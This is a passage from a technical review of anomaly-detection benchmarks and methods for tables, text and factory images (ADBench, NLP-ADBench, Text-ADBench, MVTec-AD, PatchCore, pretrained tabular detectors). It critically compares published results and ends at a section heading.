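On vowels, the detectors that compare a point with its neighbours do best, while ECOD, which looks for extreme values one feature at a time, does slightly worse than chance. This is probably because the anomalies have ordinary values in each feature but an unusual combination of them. On wine, a table of chemical measurements, the order reverses. HBOS reaches 91.4%, while CBLOF, at 25.9%, is far below chance.

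Part of the wine result may come from how the benchmark handles small tables. Wine has 129 rows, ten of them anomalies, and Han and colleagues resampled every table with fewer than 1,000 rows up to 1,000. Each row of wine therefore appears almost eight times on average, and copies of the same anomaly can appear in both the training and the test data. An anomaly with several exact copies in the training data has neighbours at distance zero, which makes kNN and LOF less accurate. HBOS is less affected, because rare values stay just as rare when every row is copied the same number of times.

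Choosing a better detector from the 14 tested would not have helped on the speech or yeast datasets. On speech, which has 400 features and 61 anomalies, all 14 scored between 49.8% and 56.0%. On yeast, where more than a third of the rows are labeled as anomalies, every detector scored below 50%, rating those rows as more typical than the rest.

Two other tables isolate the effect of the labels. Landsat and satellite contain the same 6,435 rows of satellite measurements with 36 features, but landsat has 1,333 rows labeled as anomalies and satellite has 2,036. Unsupervised detectors don't use these labels, so they learn nearly the same thing from both tables. Isolation forest nevertheless scores 70.4% on satellite and 47.6% on landsat. Deep SVDD ranks second to last on satellite and first on landsat.

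Thirteen of the 14 detectors came first, alone or tied, on at least one of the 47 tables. CBLOF came first most often, on eight tables. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work on a new table.

### What a few labels buy

In ADBench, most semi-supervised methods needed labels for no more than 1% of the training anomalies to outperform CBLOF, the best unsupervised detector on average, while most fully supervised methods needed 10%. In a table of 10,000 rows with 5% anomalies, the training part contains 350 anomalies, so 1% means three or four labels. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for semi-supervised methods and 60.8% for fully supervised ones. With 5% labelled, the medians were 81.0% and 72.7%.

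Labels help more on some datasets than on others. On donors, a table of requests for charitable donations, the best unsupervised result was 83.2%, and PReNet, a semi-supervised neural network, reached 99.9% with 1% of the anomalies labelled. On letter, which describes images of letters, the best of the 16 methods that use labels reached only 74.7% at that level, below the 86.2% that kNN reached without labels. A few labels can make a method less accurate if the labelled anomalies do not resemble the others.

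Yao and colleagues, who include several of ADBench's creators, examined labels in more detail in WSADBench (2026). It adds four sets of surveillance video to ADBench's 57 datasets, for a total of 61, and runs 36 algorithms in over 700,000 experiments. These vary how many anomalies have labels, how precise the labels are and how often they are wrong. The table gives mean average precision on the tabular datasets:

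| Method | 1% labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |

DevNet is a neural network designed to detect anomalies with few labels. It learns to score known anomalies far above the unlabelled data. CatBoost and XGBoost are general-purpose classifiers that combine many decision trees. The median unsupervised detector, which uses no labels, has an average precision of 0.365.

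With 1% of the labels, DevNet scores highest, but only 0.034 above CatBoost. CatBoost is ahead with 10% of the labels, and leads by 0.161 with all of them. At 1%, the gap between CatBoost and XGBoost is much larger than the gap between DevNet and CatBoost, and XGBoost scores below the median unsupervised detector. Whether a method was designed for anomaly detection therefore matters less than the results at 1% might suggest.

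Labels can also be wrong, and Yao and colleagues found that mislabelling normal rows as anomalies hurts most methods more than mislabelling anomalies as normal. The first error adds false examples to the known anomalies, while the second mostly removes a few real ones. Automatically cleaning the labels before training helped some methods and hurt others. When normal rows were mislabelled, cleaning raised the average precision of SOEL-NTL, one of the specialised detectors, by 9.6 percentage points but lowered DevNet's by 1.7. Yao and colleagues suspect that cleaning also removes difficult but correctly labelled rows, which the more robust methods could have learned from.

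### Anomalies of a type that nobody has labelled

In most tests of this kind, the labelled anomalies and the test anomalies come from the same mixture. But the frauds that a fraud office faces next year may differ from those it has already caught. Yao and colleagues therefore divided the anomalies in each dataset into classes and measured how far each class lay from the centre of the normal data. They labelled examples from some classes, kept the others for the test, and gradually raised the share of unseen classes among the test anomalies.

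In one version, the labelled anomaly classes lay far from the normal data and the unseen ones close to it, as if a detector were trained on crude frauds and then tested on subtle ones. Three specialised neural networks, DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD, did best when the test contained only familiar classes. As the share of unseen classes grew, their average precision fell sharply, and at moderate shares they were behind CatBoost and the pretrained models described below. When the labelled anomalies lay close to the normal data, the specialised networks were behind even with no unseen classes in the test.

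A map of DevNet's scores on photographs of metal nuts suggests why. The network gave high scores in small regions around the labelled types of defect and scores near zero to other types, even some close to the labelled ones. GANomaly, which learns to reconstruct normal data, depends much less on which anomalies have labels. Its performance stayed fairly steady as new classes appeared, and rose when those classes were far from the normal data. But it was usually no better than an unsupervised detector, so this steadiness is of limited use.

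The sharp improvement from a few labels in ADBench is an estimate of how much labels help detect anomalies like those already found. Labels can help much less with new kinds of anomaly, and the benefit depends on the method as well as on the labels.

### Tabular foundation models

CatBoost and DevNet train from scratch on each table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, most or all of them synthetic for models such as TabPFN. The user gives it the labelled training rows of a new table together with the rows to classify, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

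Yao and colleagues turned two such models, TabPFN and LimiX, into anomaly detectors by labelling the known anomalies as 1 and all other rows as 0. Some of the 0 labels are wrong because those rows include unnoticed anomalies, but the models still performed well. With five labelled anomalies per table, LimiX had an average precision of 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet. With a single labelled anomaly, the specialised methods were still competitive. TabPFN had the highest mean average precision across all the experiments, about 0.65, and the least variation.

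LimiX's lead over DevNet tended to shrink as the number of features grew, with a rank correlation of −0.44 across datasets with full labels. This matters for images and texts, whose embeddings have hundreds of features. The lead was also smaller when a simple boundary separated anomalies from normal data. LimiX was sensitive to wrong labels, while TabPFN tolerated them until both kinds of labeling error were very common.

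### Pretrained detectors that need no labels

Several groups have pretrained models to detect anomalies in a new table without any labels from it. These models are attractive because the user no longer has to choose a detector or its settings, which is very hard without labels. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Ma and colleagues of methods that make this choice automatically. Many of the methods did no better than picking at random. The better ones, which look for agreement between detectors, did not significantly beat an isolation forest with default settings.

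A pretrained detector estimates the probability that a row x is an anomaly, given the training rows C:

$$p(\text{anomaly}\mid x,C)=\int p(\text{anomaly}\mid x,\varphi)\;p(\varphi\mid C)\,d\varphi .$$

Here φ is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages over all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the training rows. Nobody can calculate the integral directly, so developers generate millions of artificial tables with known anomalies and train a network to approximate the average by predicting which rows are anomalous.

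This approach still relies on an assumption about what anomalies look like, which is now built into the artificial tables. Ding and colleagues showed this by training a separate model on each kind of artificial anomaly. A model trained on rows that break the usual relationships between columns had an AUROC of 99.4% on anomalies of that kind, but 74.8% on rows drawn from clusters with inflated spread, where plain kNN had 86.4%.

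Their own detector, OUTFORMER, learns from a mixture of five kinds of anomaly. Ding and colleagues state that it significantly outperforms every other method they tested on ADBench. Their results do not support this for the three strongest rivals. Twelve methods took part, and the p-values come from a paired test against OUTFORMER, with 0.05 as the threshold:

| Method | Average rank on ADBench | p-value against OUTFORMER |
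|---|---|---|
| OUTFORMER | 4.02 | – |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 0.12 |
| kNN | 5.05 | 0.06 |
| DTE-NP | 5.12 | 0.06 |
| LOF | 6.04 | below 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | below 0.01 |

TabPFN-OD uses TabPFN to predict each column from the others and treats large errors as a sign of an anomaly. DTE-NP is closely related to kNN. OUTFORMER beat kNN on 49% of the datasets, lost on 32% and tied on the rest. That is a good record, especially for a method that needs no tuning, but not a consistent lead.

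Ding and colleagues also assembled two new benchmarks with 1,446 datasets. Across these and ADBench, OUTFORMER's average rank by AUROC was 5.06 and DTE-NP's was 5.04, and OUTFORMER did not differ significantly from DTE-NP, kNN or TabPFN-OD. By average precision, OUTFORMER was significantly better than all three. Its advantage may therefore lie in which rows it flags first.

OUTFORMER did less well in a later comparison. Choi, Lee and Yoo (2026), in *TaskBridge*, tested 31 methods on 790 datasets from an expanded version of one of those new benchmarks. By average AUROC rank, their own method, TaskBridge, came first, DTE-NP second, kNN third and OUTFORMER tenth. TaskBridge takes a general tabular model and creates prediction tasks from the normal data, such as predicting one column from the rest. It gives high anomaly scores to rows that break the learnt pattern.

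TaskBridge was among the best three methods on 45% of the datasets, compared with 25% for DTE-NP. However, its average rank was 8.39 out of 31, so about seven other methods did better on an average dataset. Even a detector that clearly leads across hundreds of datasets is often not the best choice for a particular one.

### Overlap, tuning and clean training data

A pretrained model could gain an unfair advantage if its pretraining data included the test tables. OUTFORMER avoids this risk because it was pretrained only on synthetic data. The risk is greater for models such as TabDPT, which are pretrained on real tables, because most of ADBench's tables have been public for years.

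Synthetic data can still suit one benchmark better than another. When Ding and colleagues trained a model only on Gaussian clusters, its average score on ADBench was 0.920. Adding the other kinds of artificial table lowered the score to 0.898, and a carefully designed order of training raised it to 0.926. They attribute this partly to ADBench's anomalies, which tend to resemble Gaussian noise. A detector pretrained on such anomalies has an advantage on ADBench that it may not have on other data.

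Choi and colleagues chose TaskBridge's general settings using ADBench and then tested it on 790 other datasets. This is sound practice, and the results on those other datasets are the relevant evidence, because a high score on ADBench would show little about a method tuned on it.

Whether the training data contain anomalies matters more than either of these problems. ADBench left anomalies in the training data, whereas OUTFORMER and TaskBridge used only normal data. Wei and Armanfard (2026) tested one pretrained detector, ICLAD, in both settings on all 57 datasets. With clean training data, ICLAD had the highest average AUROC, but its ranks did not differ significantly from those of DTE-NP. With unlabelled anomalies in the training data, it did not differ significantly from CBLOF, isolation forest or MCD, a classical method designed to resist contamination. DTE-NP and LUNAR, both strong on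 clean data, performed much worse in this setting.

ICLAD's average AUROC was 84.0% in the one-class setting and 75.2% in the unsupervised one. Contamination may not account for the whole difference, because the two tests also divided the data differently. Clearer evidence comes from a version of the model that Wei and Armanfard trained only on artificial tables with clean training data. It matched the full model's 84.0% in the one-class setting but reached only 68.3% in the unsupervised setting, almost seven points below the full model. This version had learnt to treat all its training data as normal, even when the data contained anomalies.

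Other pretrained detectors have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues report that heavy contamination reduces TaskBridge's performance. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) found that versions of TabPFN extended to detection without labels become unstable when the reference data are noisy or contaminated.

Papers that cite ADBench therefore often run quite different tests. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, leaves out the 15 datasets with fewer than 30 anomalies.

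| Test | Datasets | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, unsupervised | 57 | 70% of all rows, anomalies included | The other 30% |
| Wei and Armanfard, one-class | 57 | Half of the normal rows | The other normal rows and all anomalies |
| Wei and Armanfard, unsupervised | 57 | A random sample of all rows, drawn with replacement | All rows |
| *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* | 42 | 80% split, with 8 labelled anomalies and 2% unnoticed ones among the unlabelled rows | The other 20% |

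Whether isolation forest or kNN performs better can depend on the test. When Han and colleagues trained detectors on data containing anomalies, isolation forest beat kNN on 27 of the 47 tables. When Ding and colleagues used clean training data, kNN's average rank on ADBench was more than three places better than isolation forest's.

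## Results on text, from AG News to spam

AG News contains 127,600 news articles on four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Researchers often use it to test anomaly detectors for text, but they build the test in different ways. The same method's score can differ by more than 20 points between versions.

### Three tasks made from AG News

ADBench treats each AG News topic as normal in turn, cuts the other three down to 5% of the data and averages the scores. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes World the anomaly and treats the other three topics together as normal. *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) also treats each topic as normal in turn, but it trains on clean data and does not reduce the number of anomalies.

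| | ADBench | NLP-ADBench | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | One topic | Sports, Business and Sci/Tech | One topic |
| Anomalies | The other three topics | World | The other three topics |
| Training data | 7,000 articles, 5% of them anomalies | About 66,000 normal articles | 30,000 normal articles |
| Anomalies in the test data | 5% | 12% | 75% |

The next table gives AUROC in per cent for methods that appear in two of the three tests. The first four use vectors from the same version of BERT. CVDD and DATE are detectors designed for text.

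| Method | ADBench | NLP-ADBench | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 71.8 | 74.3 | – |
| Isolation forest | 56.7 | 61.2 | – |
| ECOD | 53.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Deep SVDD | 42.5 | 66.7 | – |
| CVDD | – | 60.5 | 83.1 |
| DATE | – | 81.2 | 90.0 |

LOF scores about the same in ADBench and NLP-ADBench, but Deep SVDD scores worse than chance in ADBench and well above chance in NLP-ADBench. Both use the same embedding, so the difference comes from the task or from how each team ran the detector. The tasks differ in the choice of anomaly, the amount of training data and whether that data is clean, and we can't tell from the published scores which of these causes is responsible.

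CVDD scores 23 points lower in NLP-ADBench than in the DATE paper, and DATE scores 9 points lower. One likely reason is that normal data from three topics is broader and less distinctive than normal data from one. Settings may also matter, because Manolache and colleagues report CVDD's best result, while Li and colleagues ran every method with its default settings.

In the *Supplementary Material for ADBench*, the four best detectors on AG News all compare a text with its neighbours. LOF scores highest, and kNN is third with 64.1%. PCA, ECOD and the one-class SVM, which model the data as a whole, score between 53% and 55%. A news topic contains many smaller subjects, so an article from another topic may be unusual only compared with the articles nearest to it.

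Average precision is harder to compare between the tasks because the chance level rises from 5% in ADBench to about 12% in NLP-ADBench. LOF's average precision is higher in NLP-ADBench (25.5%) than in ADBench (14.4%), but relative to chance it falls from 2.9 times to 2.2 times.

### How DATE and CVDD score a text

DATE learns to spot replaced words. During training, it hides some words in a normal text, and a generator network fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. For example, "bank hikes prices before election" might become "bank hikes fees before referendum". A discriminator network then predicts whether each word is original or replaced, and which of a fixed set of patterns determined the hidden positions. For AG News there are 50 patterns, each hiding half of the text.

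To score a new text, DATE discards the generator and gives the discriminator the text unchanged. With T words or word pieces, the anomaly score is

$$s_{\text{DATE}}(x)=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}P(\text{word } i\text{ is original}\mid x).$$

All the words are original, and the assumption is that the discriminator will be less confident of this when the text is unlike its training data. Because the score is an average over words, a user can also see which words raised it.

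Manolache and colleagues train both of DATE's networks from scratch so that the training data includes no text on the topics treated as anomalies. BERT and OpenAI embeddings come from models pretrained on text that covers such topics, so comparing them with DATE is partly a comparison of training data.

CVDD (context vector data description) uses pretrained word vectors. It learns several "context vectors", each representing a theme in the normal data, and scores a text by its average distance from them. In NLP-ADBench it uses GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

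### What a better embedding changes

NLP-ADBench runs eight detectors on two embeddings of the same texts, so the task stays fixed while the embedding changes. One embedding is BERT's, with 768 numbers per text, and the other is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with 3,072. These are the AUROC values on AG News, in per cent:

| Detector | BERT | OpenAI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 76.9 | 92.3 | +15.3 |
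| LOF | 74.3 | 89.1 | +14.7 |
| ECOD | 63.2 | 76.4 | +13.2 |
| Isolation forest | 61.2 | 52.1 | −9.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 66.7 | 46.8 | −19.9 |

LUNAR and LOF also improve on the other seven datasets. Changing the embedding affects their scores far more than switching from one detector to the other. Isolation forest gets worse, probably because each path through a tree uses only a few of the embedding's 3,072 numbers, and no single number carries much of a text's meaning.

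Li and colleagues also tested whether the OpenAI vectors do better than BERT's simply because they are longer. They used PCA to reduce the OpenAI vectors to 768 numbers, the same length as BERT's. In this separate run, LUNAR fell only from 90.7% to 89.0%, still well above its 79.0% with BERT. LOF fell from 89.6% to 79.8%, close to its 77.1% with BERT, so their conclusion that the reduction changes performance only slightly does not hold for LOF. LOF may depend on finer differences that PCA removes.

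*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) is a larger comparison of embeddings. Its 12 tasks come from eight text collections, which do not include AG News. Detectors train on normal texts, and anomalies make up between 12% and 62.5% of the test data. For each task, Xiao and Fan combine 33 embeddings with 10 detectors. Most of the embeddings come from the language models LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, each adapted in three ways to produce text vectors.

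How a language model is adapted can matter more than which model is used. On SMS spam, kNN scores 37.5% with one version of LLaMA-2 and 94.6% with another. Both versions represent a text by the vector at its final position, but the second was also trained on labelled pairs of texts to place related texts close together. This helps kNN directly because it relies on distances.

Representing a text by its final word vector usually works better than averaging all its word vectors. One exception is the better-trained LLaMA-3 on abstracts of scientific papers, where the average AUROC over the ten detectors is 56.2% for the final vector and 63.6% for the mean.

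### Why rankings reverse between spam and news

On SMS spam in NLP-ADBench, DATE reaches 94.0%, compared with 71.9% for LUNAR on OpenAI embeddings. On AG News, LUNAR leads by 11 points. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different evidence in each kind of text. Spam messages contain phone numbers, odd formatting and urgent phrases, which DATE can pick up word by word. A World article in AG News uses ordinary news language and differs from the other articles only in its subject.

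To test this explanation, they measured three properties of each dataset. Length is the average number of BERT tokens (words or pieces of words). The lexical score is based on the 20 tokens most typical of the anomalies and is higher when they make up more of the text. Topic diversity is the entropy of the labels within the normal data. It is 0 for a single class and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 for three equally common topics. The last two columns give AUROC in per cent.

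| Dataset | Length | Lexical score | Topic diversity | DATE | LUNAR on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 39.5 | 0.040 | 1.585 | 81.2 | 92.3 |
| BBC News | 481.7 | 0.028 | 1.981 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| N24News | 1,034.2 | 0.016 | 4.437 | 74.9 | 83.2 |
| Emotion | 20.3 | 0.087 | 1.949 | 62.9 | 93.3 |
| SMS spam | 20.5 | 0.063 | 0 | 94.0 | 71.9 |
| Email spam | 238.4 | 0.024 | 0 | 97.0 | 93.4 |
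| Film reviews | 290.3 | 0.026 | 0 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 151.6 | 0.023 | 0 | 60.9 | 94.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that DATE works better on short texts with strong lexical markers, while embeddings work better on diverse topics. Eight datasets are few for a rule with three variables, and two of them do not fit it. Emotion, a collection in which texts expressing fear are the anomalies, is as short as SMS spam and has the highest lexical score, yet DATE trails LUNAR by 30 points. Email spam is long and has a low lexical score, yet DATE performs best. A word such as "scared" may be a good marker of fear without looking like a replaced word, whereas spam is a different kind of writing. The lexical score also requires labelled anomalies, so someone who has none could not use it to choose a method.

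DATE's advantage on spam does not carry over to Text-ADBench either. On the same collection of messages, DATE gets 72.9% there, while kernel density estimation on the better-trained LLaMA-2 vectors gets 95.4%. Both benchmarks use about 3,000 legitimate messages for training, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain DATE's 21-point drop. These results therefore do not show a general advantage on spam for either word-level detection or embeddings.

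### Film reviews and doubtful figures

Detectors do worst when the anomaly is a negative film review. In ADBench, all 14 unsupervised detectors score between 46% and 51% on IMDb reviews. In NLP-ADBench, all eight detectors score below 50% with BERT embeddings. Positive and negative reviews use much the same words, so a positive and a negative review of the same horror film may have more similar embeddings than two positive reviews of films in different genres.

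NLP-ADBench and Text-ADBench both use film reviews from the same source, train only on positive reviews and treat negative ones as anomalies. The best result on these reviews in NLP-ADBench is 73.7%, from ECOD on OpenAI embeddings, but ECOD with the same embedding model scores 31.4% in Text-ADBench. LOF gets similar scores in the two benchmarks, 61.6% and 64.7%.

The higher ECOD figure may be an error, because other numbers in NLP-ADBench are inconsistent. For ECOD on OpenAI embeddings of Yelp reviews, the paper reports an AUROC of 59.8% and an average precision of 86.4%. About one in six test reviews is an anomaly, and at that rate such a high average precision requires an AUROC above 80%. Isolation forest on OpenAI embeddings and Deep SVDD on BERT embeddings also have the same AUROC as each other, to four decimal places, on email spam and again on Yelp. The AG News results show neither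 problem.

Text-ADBench gives a more reliable upper figure for IMDb. Its best combination, kNN with text-embedding-3-large, reaches 73.4%, but this is the highest of 330 results, chosen using the test labels.

### What the World label measures

Li and colleagues chose World as the anomaly because its meaning differs from topics such as Sports or Technology. One of the two anomalies they print as examples reports that US stocks are expected to open higher as oil prices ease, and the other discusses the prospects for Indian shares. Both read like business news, although Business is one of the normal topics.

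A low anomaly score for these articles correctly reflects their familiar content, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the label records only the topic under which AG News filed each article. LUNAR's AUROC of 92.3% shows that it can usually recover this topic from the embedding, but not which features it uses to do so. The news agency's name may be one of them. The article on Indian shares begins with "AFP", and if such tags are more common in World articles, a detector could score well partly by recognising them.

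### Simple and deep detectors on the same embeddings

Xiao and Fan found that deep detectors have no advantage over simpler ones on language-model embeddings. The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, over their 12 tasks. The first column uses the best embedding for each detector and task, and the second averages over all 33 embeddings.

| Detector | Best embedding | All embeddings |
|---|---|---|
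| kNN | 90.7 | 77.7 |
| One-class SVM | 89.7 | 74.7 |
| Autoencoder (deep) | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| LOF | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Isolation forest | 80.5 | 68.0 |

Their conclusion is based on the first column, for which they used the test labels to pick each embedding. Without that selection, the autoencoder has the highest average, ahead of LOF by less than a point. So the results support the claim that simple detectors match deep ones, but not that they are better. A plausible reason, which Xiao and Fan also give, is that the language model's embeddings already represent the text well, so a second network has little left to learn.

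DPAD, another deep detector, scores exactly 50.00% with all three OpenAI embeddings on several tasks, which is what a detector gets if it gives every text the same score. This technical failure lowers the averages for those embeddings as well as for DPAD. On Reuters news, text-embedding-3-large averages 92.1% over the ten detectors, but 96.8% without DPAD.

### Predicting scores from other scores

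For each task, the results form a table with a row for each of 33 embeddings and a column for each of 10 detectors. Xiao and Fan found that these tables are close to low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of the variation in their entries. On most tasks, the two largest singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, make up over 90% of the sum of all ten.

In the simplest case, rank one, each embedding i has a single number uᵢ, each detector j has a single number vⱼ, and

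$$P_{ij}\approx u_i\,v_j .$$

If half of the scores are known, a program can find the u and v that best fit them and multiply these to estimate the rest. Xiao and Fan tested this by hiding half of each table. The average error ranged from 2.5% to 7.0% of the true score, depending on the task. With 70% of the scores hidden, it ranged from 5.4% to 15.3%. For 20Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts, filling in half the table took about 2 seconds, while running the experiments took 85 minutes.

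This saves time for someone who has already tested many pairs on a dataset and wants rough estimates for the others. It is less useful for finding the best pair. On 20Newsgroups, the five best pairs are within 2 points of one another, but the average error is 3.5%, or about 2.6 points for a score of 74%.

The order in which detectors rank can change with the embedding. On 20Newsgroups, PCA beats kNN by 1.3 points with one Mistral embedding but loses by 9.2 points with an OpenAI embedding. Rank-one prediction also can't reproduce such changes, because it multiplies all the vⱼ by the same positive number for a given embedding, which keeps them in the same order.

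Xiao and Fan suggest that the method can also predict performance on new datasets. Their test does not show this, because the hidden scores always came from the same dataset as the known ones. For a new dataset, someone would still need labelled anomalies to measure the first scores.

### Asking a language model directly

A language model can also judge a text without a separate detector. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *AD-LLM*, gave models the names of the normal categories and asked for an anomaly score and an explanation. In a second version, they also named the anomaly category. The models saw no training examples. The table compares AUROC, in per cent, with the best trained detector from NLP-ADBench:

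| Dataset | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, normal names only | GPT-4o, anomaly also named | DeepSeek-V3, normal names only | DeepSeek-V3, anomaly also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.3 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| BBC News | 97.3 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 95.8 |
| Film reviews | 73.7 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| N24News | 83.2 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 82.1 | 95.1 |
| SMS spam | 94.0 | 79.4 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 95.4 |

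GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always outperform the trained detectors when the prompt names the anomaly, but the task is then closer to ordinary classification. When the prompt names only the normal categories, GPT-4o outperforms the detectors on two of the five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on one. This second comparison is fairer for anomalies that nobody has anticipated, and it doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that the two models consistently outperform the detectors.

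Film reviews are the clearest success. A model told that positive reviews are normal can judge sentiment directly, even if positive and negative reviews have similar embeddings. But on AG News, naming World as the anomaly does not help GPT-4o at all, perhaps because the name does not make clear whether an article about Indian shares belongs in that category.

More detail about the normal categories can also help. When the prompt didn't name the anomaly, adding GPT-4o's own descriptions of the normal categories raised the model's score from 76.7% to 87.9% on N24News but barely changed it on AG News.

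Xiao and Fan tried a prompt with examples instead of names. They gave 100 normal texts to two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and asked the models to score new texts. The models averaged 55.9% and 54.6% over the 12 tasks, while kNN and autoencoders on embeddings from the same model families averaged between 76.8% and 81.1%. But on short film reviews, the prompted models scored 82.1% and 80.9%, and none of the embedding methods exceeded 56%.

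These low averages are weak evidence against prompting in general. The models tested in both papers are far less capable than those available in late 2026, and the small ones may not have been able to use all the examples. Llama-3-8B scored 50.00% on three tasks, including IMDb. At the average length measured in NLP-ADBench, 100 film reviews total about 29,000 tokens, more than three times the 8,191-token limit Text-ADBench lists for LLaMA-3.

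## Results on images of corrupted digits and factory defects

MNIST-C and MVTec-AD both test image embeddings, but many MNIST-C corruptions alter the whole picture, while a defect in MVTec-AD may be a scratch a few pixels wide.

### One vector for the whole image

MNIST-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, geometric distortion and superimposed zigzags, to the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset. *MNIST-C* (2019) selected them from 31 candidates, on the condition that people would still read the same digit, to test whether classifiers can ignore such changes. In ADBench, Han and colleagues instead treat clean digits as normal and corrupted ones as anomalies, so a detector must pick up the changes that a classifier should ignore.

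The *Supplementary Material for ADBench* reports that, with ResNet-18 embeddings of the digits, kNN has an AUROC of 81.3% and Deep SVDD 51.9%, barely above chance. Each figure covers many types of corruption, and results may differ widely between them, as Ruff and colleagues found for blurred and striped digits.

MVTec-AD comes from the machine-vision company MVTec and has 15 product categories. Five are textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten are objects, such as screws and pills. The training set has 3,629 images, all normal. The test set has 1,725, of which 1,258 show a defect. *Multi-AD* (2026) counts 73 types of defect, including scratches, stains, cracks and missing parts.

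In ADBench, CBLOF reaches 76.0% on MVTec-AD with one ResNet-18 vector per image. The task is difficult partly because ResNet-18 ends by averaging its features over the image. For a standard 224 × 224 pixel input, it averages a 7 × 7 grid of positions. If a defect changes a feature by 10 units at one of these 49 positions, the average changes by only 0.2, and ordinary variation between undamaged parts can easily be larger. A detector that scores each position separately can use the full 10-unit change.

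ADBench also makes the training data harder by drawing it from all the images instead of the normal-only training set, so nearly a quarter of the training images show a defect. The average category has only 357 images, so resampling has probably put copies of the same defective image in both the training and the test data, as with the wine table.

### How PatchCore works

Methods designed for factory images exceed 99% on MVTec-AD. A well-known example is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, built on the idea that one anomalous patch is enough to make an image anomalous. It works as follows:

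1. Crop the image to 224 × 224 pixels and pass it through WideResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet whose weights stay fixed.
2. Take the outputs of two intermediate layers instead of the final one. At the finer of the two, they form a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 positions, each with a vector that describes a small patch of the image.
3. Average each vector with its immediate neighbours in a 3 × 3 block, so that a small shift in the position of the object matters less.
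4. Store the vectors from all the normal training images in a memory bank.
5. Reduce the bank to a small, representative subset.
6. For a new image, find the distance from each patch to its nearest vector in the bank, and use the largest of these distances as the anomaly score.

If P(x) is the set of patch vectors of image x and M is the bank, the score is

$$s(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in M}\;\lVert p-m\rVert .$$

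PatchCore then raises this score somewhat if the nearest vector in the bank is far from its neighbours, because such a patch is rare even among normal images.

The middle layers matter because the last layers of a network trained on ImageNet encode features that distinguish dogs from cars, which help little in finding a scratch. The middle layers also retain finer detail about position.

Step 5 is necessary because the bank grows quickly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts its size at about 200,000 vectors for a typical category. PatchCore starts with one vector and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. Suppose the bank holds the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and the subset has room for two. Starting from 0, PatchCore picks 5 next, so every normal value has a close match. A random choice of two would miss 5 half the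 time, and a normal patch with that value would then look like an anomaly. PatchCore still has to collect all the vectors before discarding any. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes a variant that builds the subset within a fixed amount of memory.

PatchCore's image AUROC on MVTec-AD is 99.1% with a quarter of its memory bank and 99.0% with 1% of it. Using 1% instead of the full bank cuts the time per image from 0.6 seconds to 0.17. Roth and colleagues also counted 42 misclassified images out of 1,725, but they chose the threshold using the test labels, which a factory could not do before it had seen any defects.

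### Local features and clean training data

PatchCore scores 23 points higher than CBLOF in ADBench, but it differs in both its features and its training data. Other methods that Roth and colleagues compare help to separate the two:

| Method | Features | Training images | Image AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBLOF in ADBench | Whole image | Nearly a quarter defective | 76.0% |
| SPADE | Whole image | All normal | 85.5% |
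| Mahalanobis detector | Whole image | All normal | 95.8% |
| PatchCore | Patches | All normal | 99.1% |

SPADE scores an image by finding its nearest neighbours among whole-image vectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures the image's distance from the average normal image, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

When Roth and colleagues ran SPADE with WideResNet-50, it scored 85.3%, about 14 points below PatchCore with the same network and the same clean training data. Much of that gap must come from something other than PatchCore's local features, such as SPADE's distance measure or choice of layers, because the Mahalanobis detector, like SPADE, uses whole images and is only 3.3 points behind PatchCore.

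Roth and colleagues also varied the number of patches. Keeping every third position in each direction leaves 100 patches instead of 784 and lowers the AUROC to 96.8%. Detailed local features therefore help, but on MVTec-AD they may add only a few points to a good whole-image method.

The gain from clean data is harder to estimate. The two whole-image methods with clean training data score 10 and 20 points above CBLOF, but they also use different detectors, and ADBench uses a smaller network and a different test set. Separating the causes would require testing one detector with whole-image and with patch features, each trained on clean and on contaminated data. Neither Han and colleagues nor Roth and colleagues did this.

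Chen (2026) found that on MVTec LOCO, a related dataset, the AUROC of ordinary image detectors fell significantly as more anomalies entered the training data. PatchCore might be vulnerable because, if its bank contains a scratched patch, similar scratches will have a close match and get low scores. The subsampling could make this worse, because it favours vectors far from the others, which are likely to include defects.

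### Measuring how well a detector locates a defect

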